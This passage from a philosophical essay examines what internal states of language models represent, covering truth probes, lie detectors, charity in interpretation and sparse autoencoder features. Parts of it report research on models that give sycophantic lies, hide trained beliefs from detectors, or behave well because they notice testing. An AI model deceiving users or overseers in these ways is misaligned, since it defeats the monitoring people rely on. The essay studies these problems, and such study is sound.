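| Selection for accuracy (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Fever | Yes, unless training in fact selected for agreement with the raters |
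| Role in a capacity that a researcher chooses | Whatever information contributes to that capacity | No, because roles alone set no standard |
| The clinic's use (*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*) | Fever, if tracking it is how the state helps | Yes, unless it tracks only fever in people who feel hot |
| The history of words (Cappelen and Dever) | Fever, if the state inherits the word's content | Yes |

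The disagreement matters less when people's medical beliefs are true, since a state that tracks those beliefs will then usually also track the illness. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have competence relevant to the world without having states directed at the world, at least in the case of understanding. A chatbot whose states represent the beliefs of good doctors could be an excellent adviser. But a researcher who monitors the fever state to check whether the chatbot is wrong needs to know which row is right, because on some rows the state is accurate even though the chatbot sends the woman home.

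Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models represent the world according to several leading theories, including ones based on information and on structure. This evidence doesn't settle the dispute about functions, because probes and structural comparisons would give the same results for the fever state on every row of the table.

The table leaves out another possibility. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that a model's states may have contents that don't match any human concept, because the pressures that shaped them were so unlike ours. The fever state might track some mixture of temperature, worry and the way people write late at night. It would then be hard even to ask in English whether the state was mistaken about the woman.

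### Identical weights produced by chance

If content depends on history, two systems that are exactly alike can represent different things. Donald Davidson illustrated this in 1987 with Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to rearrange its molecules into a perfect copy of Davidson. The copy walks and talks as he would, but it has never learned any words or met his friends, and Davidson denied that it had thoughts about them.

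Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt Davidson's Swampman thought experiment to language models. In their version, someone sets a new model's weights at random, and they happen to match those of a fully trained model. The two models would give every patient the same advice, and every intervention on the fever state would have the same effects in both. Even so, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the accidental model's states are not about anything, at least at first. The model has no causal history connecting it to the world, and no process selected its states for anything, so there is no principled way to call some of its outputs successes and others failures.

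Their first reason seems weaker than the second. As soon as patients begin to write to the accidental model, its fever state will correlate with their fevers as closely as the trained model's does, but it will still lack a function.

Following Shea, they add that even brief learning would begin to give states functions. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, since the accidental model would lack content only until it had learned something. It also raises the question of what more training could add to a state that is already useful. Presumably feedback stabilises such a state if it would have altered a less useful one, even when the useful state barely changes. But this implies that the fever state can acquire content without behaving differently, and that a researcher examining the weights would not notice.

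Coelho Mollo and Millière also compare two models with the same weights. One is trained to predict text and then fine-tuned, while the other is only trained to predict text and reaches the same weights by chance. They think the second model's states have whatever content text prediction can provide, but lack the content that the first model's states get from fine-tuning. On the view in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the same fever state would then presumably represent human beliefs in the first model and word statistics in the second.

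Someone who thinks norms are dispensable will find it hard to believe that two models that process every message identically could differ in content, since the difference couldn't help explain what either will do next. A defender of etiological functions can reply that content instead explains why the trained model gives good advice. Its states track fever because training rewarded states that did, while the accidental model's states track fever only by luck.

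The deployment account gives a different result because it makes functions independent of how a system came about. If the clinic installed the accidental model, its fever state would have the same function as the trained model's. Most of the clinic's staff would probably agree. A stone that happens to have a sharp edge becomes a knife when someone starts cutting with it, and it can then be too blunt for the job. But if nobody had designed a trained model for medicine or used it for that purpose, its fever state would have no medical function, however much its training rewarded accuracy about illness.

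### One model with two uses

Suppose a polling company uses the clinic's model to predict what the public believes about symptoms, and most people share the raters' belief that someone who feels cold can't have a fever. When the company enters a description of a shivering patient, the fever state has a low value, and the model correctly predicts that most people would think the patient has no fever. At the clinic, the same value leads to bad advice. If a state's function comes from how it is used, the fever state seems to represent fever at the clinic and public opinion at the polling company.

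Both uses could occur in a single conversation, if a nurse read the chatbot's reply as advice while a pollster recorded it as evidence of what people think. The same activation would then have two contents, one false and one true.

A defender of deployment functions can accept this. Artefacts often have several functions, and a state can without contradiction misrepresent relative to one use and not to another. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that this suits interpretability research, because researchers mostly want to know how parts of a model contribute to the tasks people now use it for. If training rewarded agreement with the raters, the fever state may be doing exactly what training shaped it to do, but the clinic would still want to know that it fails patients who shiver.

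The drawback is that content can change when nothing in the computer does. If the clinic sold the model to the polling company, the fever state would immediately stop representing fever, though it would still respond to the same messages in the same way. On the etiological account, its content would stay the same until someone retrained the model. Whether a chatbot is lying presumably doesn't depend on who owns it, so etiological content is more useful for finding out what the model itself takes to be true, for example when someone suspects it of lying.

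So a standard set by users may not be the system's own. Martínez made a similar complaint about scientists choosing the standard for tree rings. On the deployment account, though, users don't choose the state's content by interpreting it. They decide only what the chatbot is for, and they may be wrong about what its parts do, as the Romans might have been wrong about their concrete. But the chatbot's purpose still comes from its users, as the concrete's came from the Romans.

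Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, describes a stricter kind of representation, in which a misrepresentation must be a failure within the system's own organisation and not just a mismatch that an observer notices. Wu allows that states without this feature may count as representations in a weaker sense. Neither the clinic's purposes nor the raters' preferences obviously meet the stricter requirement, because the chatbot has no access to the clinic's purposes and the training that used the raters' preferences is over.

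The chatbot can still correct itself during a conversation. If the shivering woman writes that a nurse has just measured her temperature at 39.4°, the fever state may rise and the chatbot may withdraw its advice. Something in the system has treated the earlier value as wrong, without a user supplying the standard. But the raters also influenced which evidence the chatbot relies on, so if they were sure enough that a cold person can't have a fever, it may tell her that the thermometer is broken.

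## A direction that separates true from false statements: the norms of interpretation

A clinic that could read its chatbot's fever state would still need a new probe for every other illness. A single direction that separates what the model takes to be true from what it takes to be false, on any subject, would be far more useful. Researchers have been looking for such a truth direction for several years, mainly hoping to catch models that lie.

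Calling a direction in a network's activations a "truth direction" already assigns it content. Prominent philosophers who studied how to work out a creature's beliefs from scratch held that an interpreter has to assume the creature is mostly right and mostly rational. If that also applies to networks, researchers need norms to infer beliefs from activations.

### Affirmative and negated statements

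In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's activations for statements they had labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". It was accurate on their datasets, but none of the statements contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein recall in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that when they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", the classifier's accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. This happened even when they had trained it on some other negated sentences.

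Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that a simple linear probe could separate true statements from false ones, and that the same direction worked for other topics and sentence structures. They could also change whether a model treated a statement as true by changing activations along that direction. But the direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed that there are two truth directions. One, t_G, separates true from false whether or not the sentence is negated. The other, t_P, separates them correctly for affirmative statements but reverses them for negated ones.

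A simplified calculation shows how this could explain the classifier's failure. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation extends gτ along t_G and qτp along t_P, and the two directions are at right angles. True affirmative statements are then at (g, q) and false ones at (−g, −q), so a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (g, q). Its score for any statement is

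gτ × g + qτp × q = τ(g² + q²p).

For affirmative statements this is τ(g² + q²), which always has the right sign. For negated statements it is τ(g² − q²). The probe classifies negated statements correctly if g is larger than q, reverses true and false if q is larger, and can't separate them if the two are equal.

All three cases seem to occur at different depths of a single network. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%, and probes trained on affirmative statements misclassified almost all negated ones. Perhaps the early layers encode only the association between Paris and France, which is also present in "Paris is not in France". At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied,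 each direction explained about a third. By the middle layers, t_G dominated, and the probes handled negated statements well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing, not a general feature of how it encodes truth.

### One truth direction or many

Probes now have trouble with negation mostly in weaker models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes could handle negated statements on six topics. The probes failed on all six in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

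Poulis and colleagues report another failure to generalize. They score a probe by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher value than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A probe trained on statements about whether two cities are in the same country scored only 0.57 on statements about how many of five cities are in a country. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82 on them, so the activations carried the information, though not along the first probe's direction. The largest model in the study had 9 billion weights, and larger models may do better.

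In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement, including these lies, did well on each kind. They infer that a model has many truth directions, some general and some specific to one subject, and that earlier researchers disagreed because they had found different ones.

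Training a model to be a chatbot seems to make sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before that training and 0.62 after.

### The other 40 statements

Even a probe that works on every topic may be tracking what is widely believed rather than what is true. Suppose a researcher tests an internal state on 1,000 statements, of which 960 are either both true and widely believed or neither. The other 40 are popular misconceptions and truths that most people reject. The table compares two states she could have found.

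| State | Correct on the 960 | Correct on the 40 | Score as a truth detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks popular belief perfectly | 960 | 0 | 96% |
| Tracks truth, with random errors 4% of the time | About 922 | About 38 | 96% |

Only the 40 statements distinguish the two readings, and a careful researcher is likely to remove many of them because she needs labels that nobody will dispute. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on settled claims many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. If the researcher drops 30 of the 40 as too contentious, the wrong reading looks better, because the score of a state that tracks popular belief rises from 96% (960 out of 1,000) to 99% (960 out of 970).

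No choice of statements can rule out one rival interpretation, which is that the direction represents what people like the researcher accept rather than what is true. The researcher labels a statement "true" only if she accepts it, so her labels can't distinguish the two.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built real counterparts to the 40 statements. They made three datasets in which truth goes against some other property that a probe might have learned:

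- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and says to put the answer in square brackets. The false answer, "[11]", follows the instruction, and the true answer, "(13)", doesn't.
- Likelihood: the prompt includes earlier questions with wrong answers, which a scoring rule rewards, so the model is more likely to answer the next one wrongly too.
- Persona belief: the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as a wrong answer to a sum, and who may or may not say so.

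Each of the eight existing probes tested failed on at least one of the three datasets. A new probe trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions passed on all three.

That is real progress, but the new probe could be tracking what the assistant normally says rather than what is true. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to know whether probes follow what the ordinary assistant believes, even when the model is playing a flat-earther or a medieval physician, so they discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. In the remaining questions, what the assistant normally says always matches what is true. A probe that tracks what the assistant normally says may be exactly what is needed for catching lies, but it would not help a clinic whose chatbot sincerely gives shivering patients the wrong advice.

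Whether a probe has failed can also depend on what counts as a lie. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted its *true* statements as lies because the user expected false ones. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes, so the same true statements would count as honest. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would misclassify all of these statements under the first definition but classify them correctly under the second.

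### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers failed to find beliefs partly because they had not decided what they were looking for. They propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

| Requirement | What it demands | What kind of requirement it is |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | A standard of correctness |
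| Coherence | It is consistent across negation, "and", "or" and rephrasing | A norm of rationality |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it the same way for cities, numbers and people | A practical need of interpreters |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to choose its output | Causal, though "as one relies on a belief" may add a norm |

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, which would have been a norm of rationality. A model trained entirely on lies could meet that standard while being wrong about everything. They chose to require accuracy instead because it is easier to test and because true beliefs, unlike merely reasonable ones, should help explain why the model does so well.

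Coherence rules out a state that assigns a probability of 0.9 both to "Paris is in France" and to "Paris is not in France". We can check for coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, we can't count the stars in the Milky Way, but we know that their number is either odd or even, so the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues used a version of coherence to search for beliefs without labels. Herrmann and Levinstein object that too many things are coherent, including the facts of a consistent fictional world and, more or less, what most Westerners believe.

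Coherence can't even distinguish truth from falsehood. Suppose an interpreter reads the state for "true" as "false" and the reverse. Negation still works, because exactly one of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" comes out true. To keep the reading consistent, the interpreter must also read "and" as "or" and "or" as "and". Otherwise, when A is true and B is false, A would come out false but "A and B" would come out true. With both swaps, the reading preserves all the internal relations, like the mirror-image map of the four cities, and only accuracy excludes it.

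Uniformity is the least troubling requirement for someone who rejects the norm claim, because Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic. They would accept a model that stored different beliefs in different layers if researchers had a theory of where to look.

To test whether the model uses this state, a researcher might push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was presumably relying on that state. The test is generally harder than it was for "keys" and "is", because how someone acts on a belief depends on what she wants. A model trying to deceive people also does better with true beliefs, but it acts on them quite differently from an honest model.

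The requirements of uniformity and use may conflict in practice. Ying and colleagues changed the activations of a model with 8 billion weights while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Using directions specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5% on average, whereas using the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The general direction best meets the uniformity requirement, but it did worse on use than most of the specific ones in this test. The effects are small, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. Using the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more.

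### Radical interpretation and the intentional stance

The requirements of accuracy and coherence come from an older philosophical problem. In 1973, Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker without already knowing anything about her beliefs or her language, a task he called radical interpretation. Suppose she says "Es regnet" whenever it rains. She may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. Her behaviour fits both interpretations, because an interpreter who gives her words an odd meaning can always explain what she says by also attributing an odd belief to her.

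Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter looks for meanings that make most of the speaker's beliefs true and consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein stress that the interpreter should begin with obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and leave quantum computing for later. They similarly limit their accuracy requirement to questions the model should be able to answer.

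David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 with a version of the problem about a man called Karl. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, but Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about Karl and must work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Lewis also uses a different principle of charity, under which we attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training.

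This difference matters for the clinic's chatbot, which learned from raters who thought that people who feel cold can't have a fever. An interpreter who only wants the chatbot to be right may read its low fever state as "people like the raters would say there is no fever". An interpreter who follows Lewis can read it as "no fever" and call it a mistake, since anybody with that training would make the same mistake.

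Daniel Dennett relied on rationality more directly. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this when they expect a chess computer to protect its queen. For Dennett, a system that we can reliably predict this way has beliefs, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

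Which beliefs we attribute to a model can depend heavily on which behaviour we are trying to predict. For example, when a model plays a flat-earther, we best predict what it says in that conversation by assuming it believes the Earth is flat, but we best predict its behaviour across many conversations by assuming it knows the Earth is round and is playing a part.

### Solving for an AI system's attitudes

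Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, updates Lewis's project to start from the computational facts about an AI system (its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history) and relevant facts about its environment. Chalmers wants to use these facts to derive the system's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards something that can be true or false. Lewis's task was imaginary because nobody has that much information about a person's brain, but researchers can have nearly all of this information about a network.

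Finding out which concepts are active isn't enough for this. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system whose goal is to kill humans and in one whose goal is not to kill them. The same proposition could also be the content of a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers therefore proposes thought logging, in which one system would keep a running list of another's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

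Existing truth probes fall far short of this. They need labelled examples, so they can't detect a thought that nobody anticipated, and there is no obvious way to extend them to goals. Researchers have started to combine probes. Feng and colleagues trained separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name the model had bound to which country, so that they could read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

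Chalmers expects the programme to take decades, partly because it needs a theory of how physical or computational facts give a state its content, and nobody has a complete one. He thinks such a theory will probably combine the information a state carries with how the system uses it. He treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a test the theory must pass, not as part of what determines content. This favours those who deny that representation requires norms. But he also thinks that having beliefs and desires partly consists in tending to do what one believes will bring about what one desires. That is a minimal norm of rationality, though one could equally regard it as a description of how beliefs and desires cause action.

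### What charity can hide

If charity means interpreting a system so that it is right as often as possible, it hides systematic errors. The state that tracks popular belief perfectly is right about all 1,000 statements if we interpret it as representing what is widely believed, but wrong about 40 if we interpret it as representing what is true. An interpreter who maximises accuracy must choose the first interpretation and will never discover that the model shares 40 common misconceptions. The horse detector's mistakes likewise stopped counting as errors when we let it represent whatever it correlated with best.

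Davidson's principle doesn't demand this, because being right about 960 statements in 1,000 clearly counts as being mostly right. Its defenders add that we can identify an error only against a background of accuracy. If someone calls a cow in a dark field a horse, we can say she is wrong about that animal because she is right about so much else. If she also said that horses have wings, live underground and are made of glass, we would begin to doubt that she was talking about horses.

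This is a good reply to the charge that charity makes error impossible, but it doesn't settle which reading to choose, since both make the state accurate on the 960. A researcher could decide between them by testing how the state affects the model's output. Suppose the state has a high value for the popular but false statement that goldfish forget everything within seconds, and she lowers that value. If the state records what the model takes to be true, the model should stop using the claim in its advice about keeping goldfish but still say that most people believe it. If the state records popular belief, the model should keep using the claim in its advice but stop saying that most people believe it.

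The experiment still requires some charity about the model's words and reasoning. We have to assume that the model means what we mean by "most people believe" and that it gives sensible advice in light of what it takes to be true, but we don't have to assume that it is usually right.

Deception is a different problem, because an interpreter who takes statements at face value will believe a consistent liar. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold beliefs that they hide. On models that were only prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better as the models became more capable. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or word probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 82% across lies and honest answers. Cooney attributes this partly to the models'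 beliefs having been verified by reading the same kind of reasoning.

Even testing the lie detectors therefore required someone to trust what a model wrote, this time in its reasoning. Chalmers warns that such reasoning often misreports what happens inside a model. Defenders of the principle of charity can reply that they never meant it to cover every statement. A successful liar needs an accurate picture of the world, so an interpreter can assume that a model's beliefs are mostly true without assuming that its statements report them.

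Charity may also make a strange system look familiar. The researcher chooses the statements, words them in her own language and labels them true or false by her own judgment, so a state that roughly matches one of her concepts will seem to be that concept with a few errors. Chalmers allows that AI systems may have some attitudes and propositions that our language cannot express, and a thought log might need new notation for them. Davidson's defenders could answer that if nothing in a system came close to our concepts, we would have no grounds for saying it had beliefs.

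On that answer, charity is part of what makes something a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein read both Davidson and Lewis as holding this about coherence, so that without some coherence there are no beliefs to find. They themselves claim only that if a model has no state that meets their four requirements, it wouldn't be very useful to say that it has beliefs. An opponent of the norm claim can accept this as advice to interpreters, like the advice the codebreaker followed.

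The opponent of norms still has to say what makes a state represent truth. Appealing to causes is harder here than it was for horses, because "Paris is in France" and "7 + 6 = 13" have no common physical effect that could trigger the state. Correlation leaves the 40 statements undecided. The best remaining candidate is how the model uses the state, such as whether it acts on the statement, draws conclusions from it and drops it when the evidence changes. These are all causal facts, but a defender of norms will ask why these particular effects amount to taking a statement to be true. That is hard to answer without saying that a rational believer would treat the statement this way.

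### Looking inside or watching behaviour

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein base their case for representation mostly on internal evidence. They cite the information and structure in a model's states, the states' effects on its output, their role in familiar patterns of reasoning, and the way training selected them. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games is suggestive, but they consider the evidence inconclusive.

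Internal evidence is appealing because we have much less behaviour to go on with a language model than with a person, but complete access to its workings. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the shortage of behavioural evidence with a standard way of finding out how confident people are. An experimenter asks someone for the probability x that a claim is true, then pays her $1 − (1 − x)² if it is true and $1 − x² if it is false. If she is 70% confident, she can expect to earn 79 cents on average by announcing 0.7, but only 70 cents by announcing certainty. If she wants the money, she will therefore report her actual confidence. This method is hard to use with a language model because nobody can pay it, and it isn't clear that it would care about the money.

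Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think this gets the order of investigation wrong. They borrow an argument from neuroscience that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. One has to see birds fly before asking what feathers contribute. Similarly, they think researchers should first study how a model behaves across many situations by varying its instructions, the conversation so far and the tools it can use.

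Their strongest example is the distinction between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the trial, and argue consistently from that assumption, without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does and fits with what else she says, so a state of acceptance in a model could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the situation, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what people accept depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on a list of labelled statements can't detect this difference.

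Friedman and Duede also describe a study by Geng and colleagues that looked only at models' behavior. The researchers asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then watched whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. Both the models' stated views and their choices shifted after they debated the subject or read about it. Someone deciding whether to trust a model in long conversations can use this result without settling whether the model has beliefs.

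Behaviour is also better evidence than it used to be. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could say that language models simply output probabilities for the next token, but many models now run code, search the web and send emails. But a model that notices when people are testing it may behave well for that reason, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. Researchers can also see all of a network's numbers without knowing what they mean, and the 40 statements made that meaning very hard to establish.

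The argument for varying the context doesn't favour behaviour over activations, though, because researchers can vary the context when they study either one. Von Klinski and colleagues changed the persona and the instructions and checked whether each probe still separated true statements from false ones. The same method could help show whether the truth direction records what a model believes or only what it accepts. A researcher could ask the clinic's chatbot about a drug dose, first as a quiz question and then for a real child, and read the truth direction each time. If the reading changes when only the stakes change, it probably records what the model accepts. If the chatbot's answer changes but the reading doesn't, the reading is the better candidate for a belief.

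## A feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge": content as a researcher's description

Researchers who look for a truth direction know in advance what content they hope to find, but they can also split a network's activations into features first and then decide what to call each one. In 2024, Anthropic did this with one of its language models and labelled one feature "Golden Gate Bridge". Some philosophers think such a label is only a convenient description. If so, there may be no fact about which label is correct.

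### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

Language models seem to distinguish far more things than a layer has units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. To separate them, researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to take an activation apart and rebuild it from a few pieces. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write the two steps as

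z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc) and x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

The activation is x, and z is a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature. The function σ sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the weights so that x̂ comes close to x even though only a few features are active.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It scores an activation by how far it extends along each direction, then keeps only the highest score. For (3, 4) the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so it keeps the third feature at 5 and rebuilds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). For (3, 0) it keeps the first feature at 3. Real autoencoders are much larger. Those in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) have 16,384 or 65,536 features, and some types keep about 80 or 160 active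 at a time.

The autoencoder is trained without labels for its features. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and have a language model describe what they have in common. They can then check whether the description predicts which new passages will activate the feature.

The bridge feature, found in Claude 3 Sonnet, was active on passages about the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. The researchers then amplified the feature by adding more of its direction to the model's activations. In the small example, raising the third feature from 5 to 50 means adding 45 × (0.6, 0.8) = (27, 36) to the activation. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. For a day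 in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with the feature amplified. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

The amplification showed that the feature affects what the model writes, which a list of activating passages can't show. Liu and Deng think researchers can learn about such effects for many features by examining the weights, without collecting any passages. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine what activates it, and an output direction, which it adds to the activation. Comparing the encoder weights with the model's vectors for input tokens indicates which words activate the feature, and comparing the output direction with the weights that produce the model's output indicates which words the feature makes more probable.

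The text that activates a feature can differ from the text the feature makes more likely. For example, a feature might respond to "Golden" and make "Gate" more probable. Someone who looked only at the activating passages might label it "gold".

In one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Liu and Deng found a feature that promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and another that promotes "Ex", "ex" and "exh", which seems to concern spelling. On average, only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models they studied promoted a coherent group of words, though the figure depends on the thresholds chosen. Other features may do something that no word describes, such as changing which earlier parts of the text the next layer attends to.

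To test the method, they switched off 100 of the coherent features in each of several layers and measured how much the score changed for the word each feature was supposed to promote. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For comparable features without a coherent group of words, it was only 0.02 to 0.13. The weights therefore predict how these features affect words, but they can't show whether a feature that promotes "bridge" is about bridges.

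### Do the same features come back?

If a label describes something in the model, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should presumably find it too. In earlier work summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest.

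Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead. They paired each autoencoder's features with those of one trained on 500 million tokens, and counted a match as strict only if the paired features had similar input directions and similar output directions. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. For another type, the figure rose from 28% to 47%. The autoencoders trained on less data often reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens. More data also didn't consistently improve how well labels predicted activations, so a label can pass the usual test even if its feature does not recur.

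Paired features could also have very different labels. In one moderately similar pair, the small autoencoder's feature was labelled "words related to medical topics", while the large one's was labelled as mathematical expressions and code. In a very similar pair, both features had nearly the same label, comparative words such as those that come before "than".

A researcher should check whether the bridge feature recurs across autoencoders before treating it as one of the model's own units, although none of this shows that the feature is unstable. If only the subspace recurs, it is a better candidate for the vehicle, and the label partly describes how one autoencoder happened to divide that subspace.

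### Egan's gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that even a perfectly stable internal state has content only as part of a scientist's way of presenting a theory. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument to answer it. Egan distinguishes the theory proper, which explains how a system does something, from the gloss, which helps readers see how the theory bears on what they wanted to know. The theory proper covers the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the external things its states regularly occur with. Egan holds that the theory proper is enough to explain both success and occasional failure.

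Content would belong to the theory proper only if scientists classified internal states partly by content and some natural relation determined that content independently of anyone's purposes. Egan argues that neither condition is met. Scientists classify states by the functions they compute, and a mechanism could keep computing the same function while its content changed. As for the second condition, a brain area that responds to faces also responds to face-like shapes and to two dots above a curved line. A scientist chooses "face" as the content because she and her readers are interested in face recognition.

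For the bridge feature, the theory proper would include the weights, the computation and the statistics of which inputs activate the feature. These could explain why the amplified model recommended paying the toll without mentioning what the feature represents. A reader can still learn very quickly from the label what to expect, and the label isn't arbitrary, since "Eiffel Tower" would lead her to expect the wrong things.

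On this view, a scientist needs only the norms of good explanation, such as accuracy, simplicity and relevance to her question. That seems to undercut the norm claim, because if nothing determines a state's content, we don't need a standard of correctness to determine it. However, Egan's theory proper is supposed to explain failure as well as success, and a system can fail only at some task. The same weights explain why the model recommended the toll, whether we count that as failing to give sensible advice or succeeding at talking about the bridge.

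### What representational talk does for a science

Another philosopher, Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks we should ask what talk of representation does for a science before we ask what representation is. He answers that it lets scientists use a structure in a system's surroundings as a model of what happens inside the system. For example, the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device, track the sun and moon. Researchers who ask which astronomical relationship one of its parts represents are looking for one that would describe how the part moves. Similarly, the geometry of a mouse's journey can model how its brain works out the shortest way home.

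Richmond doesn't offer this as a definition of representation, because one person's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, would be an excellent model of another's without representing it. He thinks scientists don't need a definition, much as ecologists can explain how losing trees affected fish without saying exactly what makes something a tree.

What a state represents then depends on which model works best. For example, activity in a mouse's hippocampus correlates with both the mouse's location and the direction it intends to turn. But it correlates with the intended turn only because mice tend to move to one side as they prepare to turn, so Richmond favours the model based on location.

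He explains misrepresentation as a kind of idealisation. Mineralogists call a crystal imperfect when it departs from the pattern they are studying, and they often ignore the imperfection. If tiredness makes the face area of someone's brain respond to a non-face, calling the response a misrepresentation marks it as something the model can leave out. Scientists may want to keep other errors in the model, such as seeing faces in electrical outlets, because these reveal how the mechanism works. Whether the response to a perfect fake face counts as an error depends on which model is more useful.

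This gives a good account of how researchers use the word "error", but it makes errors depend on what the researchers are trying to explain, which Richmond can accept. A researcher studying how well a network recognises horses could call the horse detector's firings at cows misrepresentations, while another studying how it responds to outlines could treat the same firings as normal.

### Heemskerk's defence of content

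Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions but argues that content sometimes meets them. His example is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques. Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on pictures of 200 faces and used the landmarks to define 25 dimensions of shape, such as a combination of hairline, face width and eye height. Another 25 described appearance apart from shape, such as skin texture. They then generated faces that varied along all 50 dimensions and recorded how individual cells responded.

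Some cells responded mainly to a face's shape and others mainly to its appearance. Both kinds computed the same function, the dot product of the 50 numbers describing the face and the cell's own 50 numbers. Their locations also overlapped, with some cells of each kind found where the other was more common. So Chang and Tsao distinguished the two kinds by what the cells were about. Egan could reply that dot products with different numbers are different functions. Heemskerk answers that only the cell's response to features of real stimuli explains why it has those numbers.

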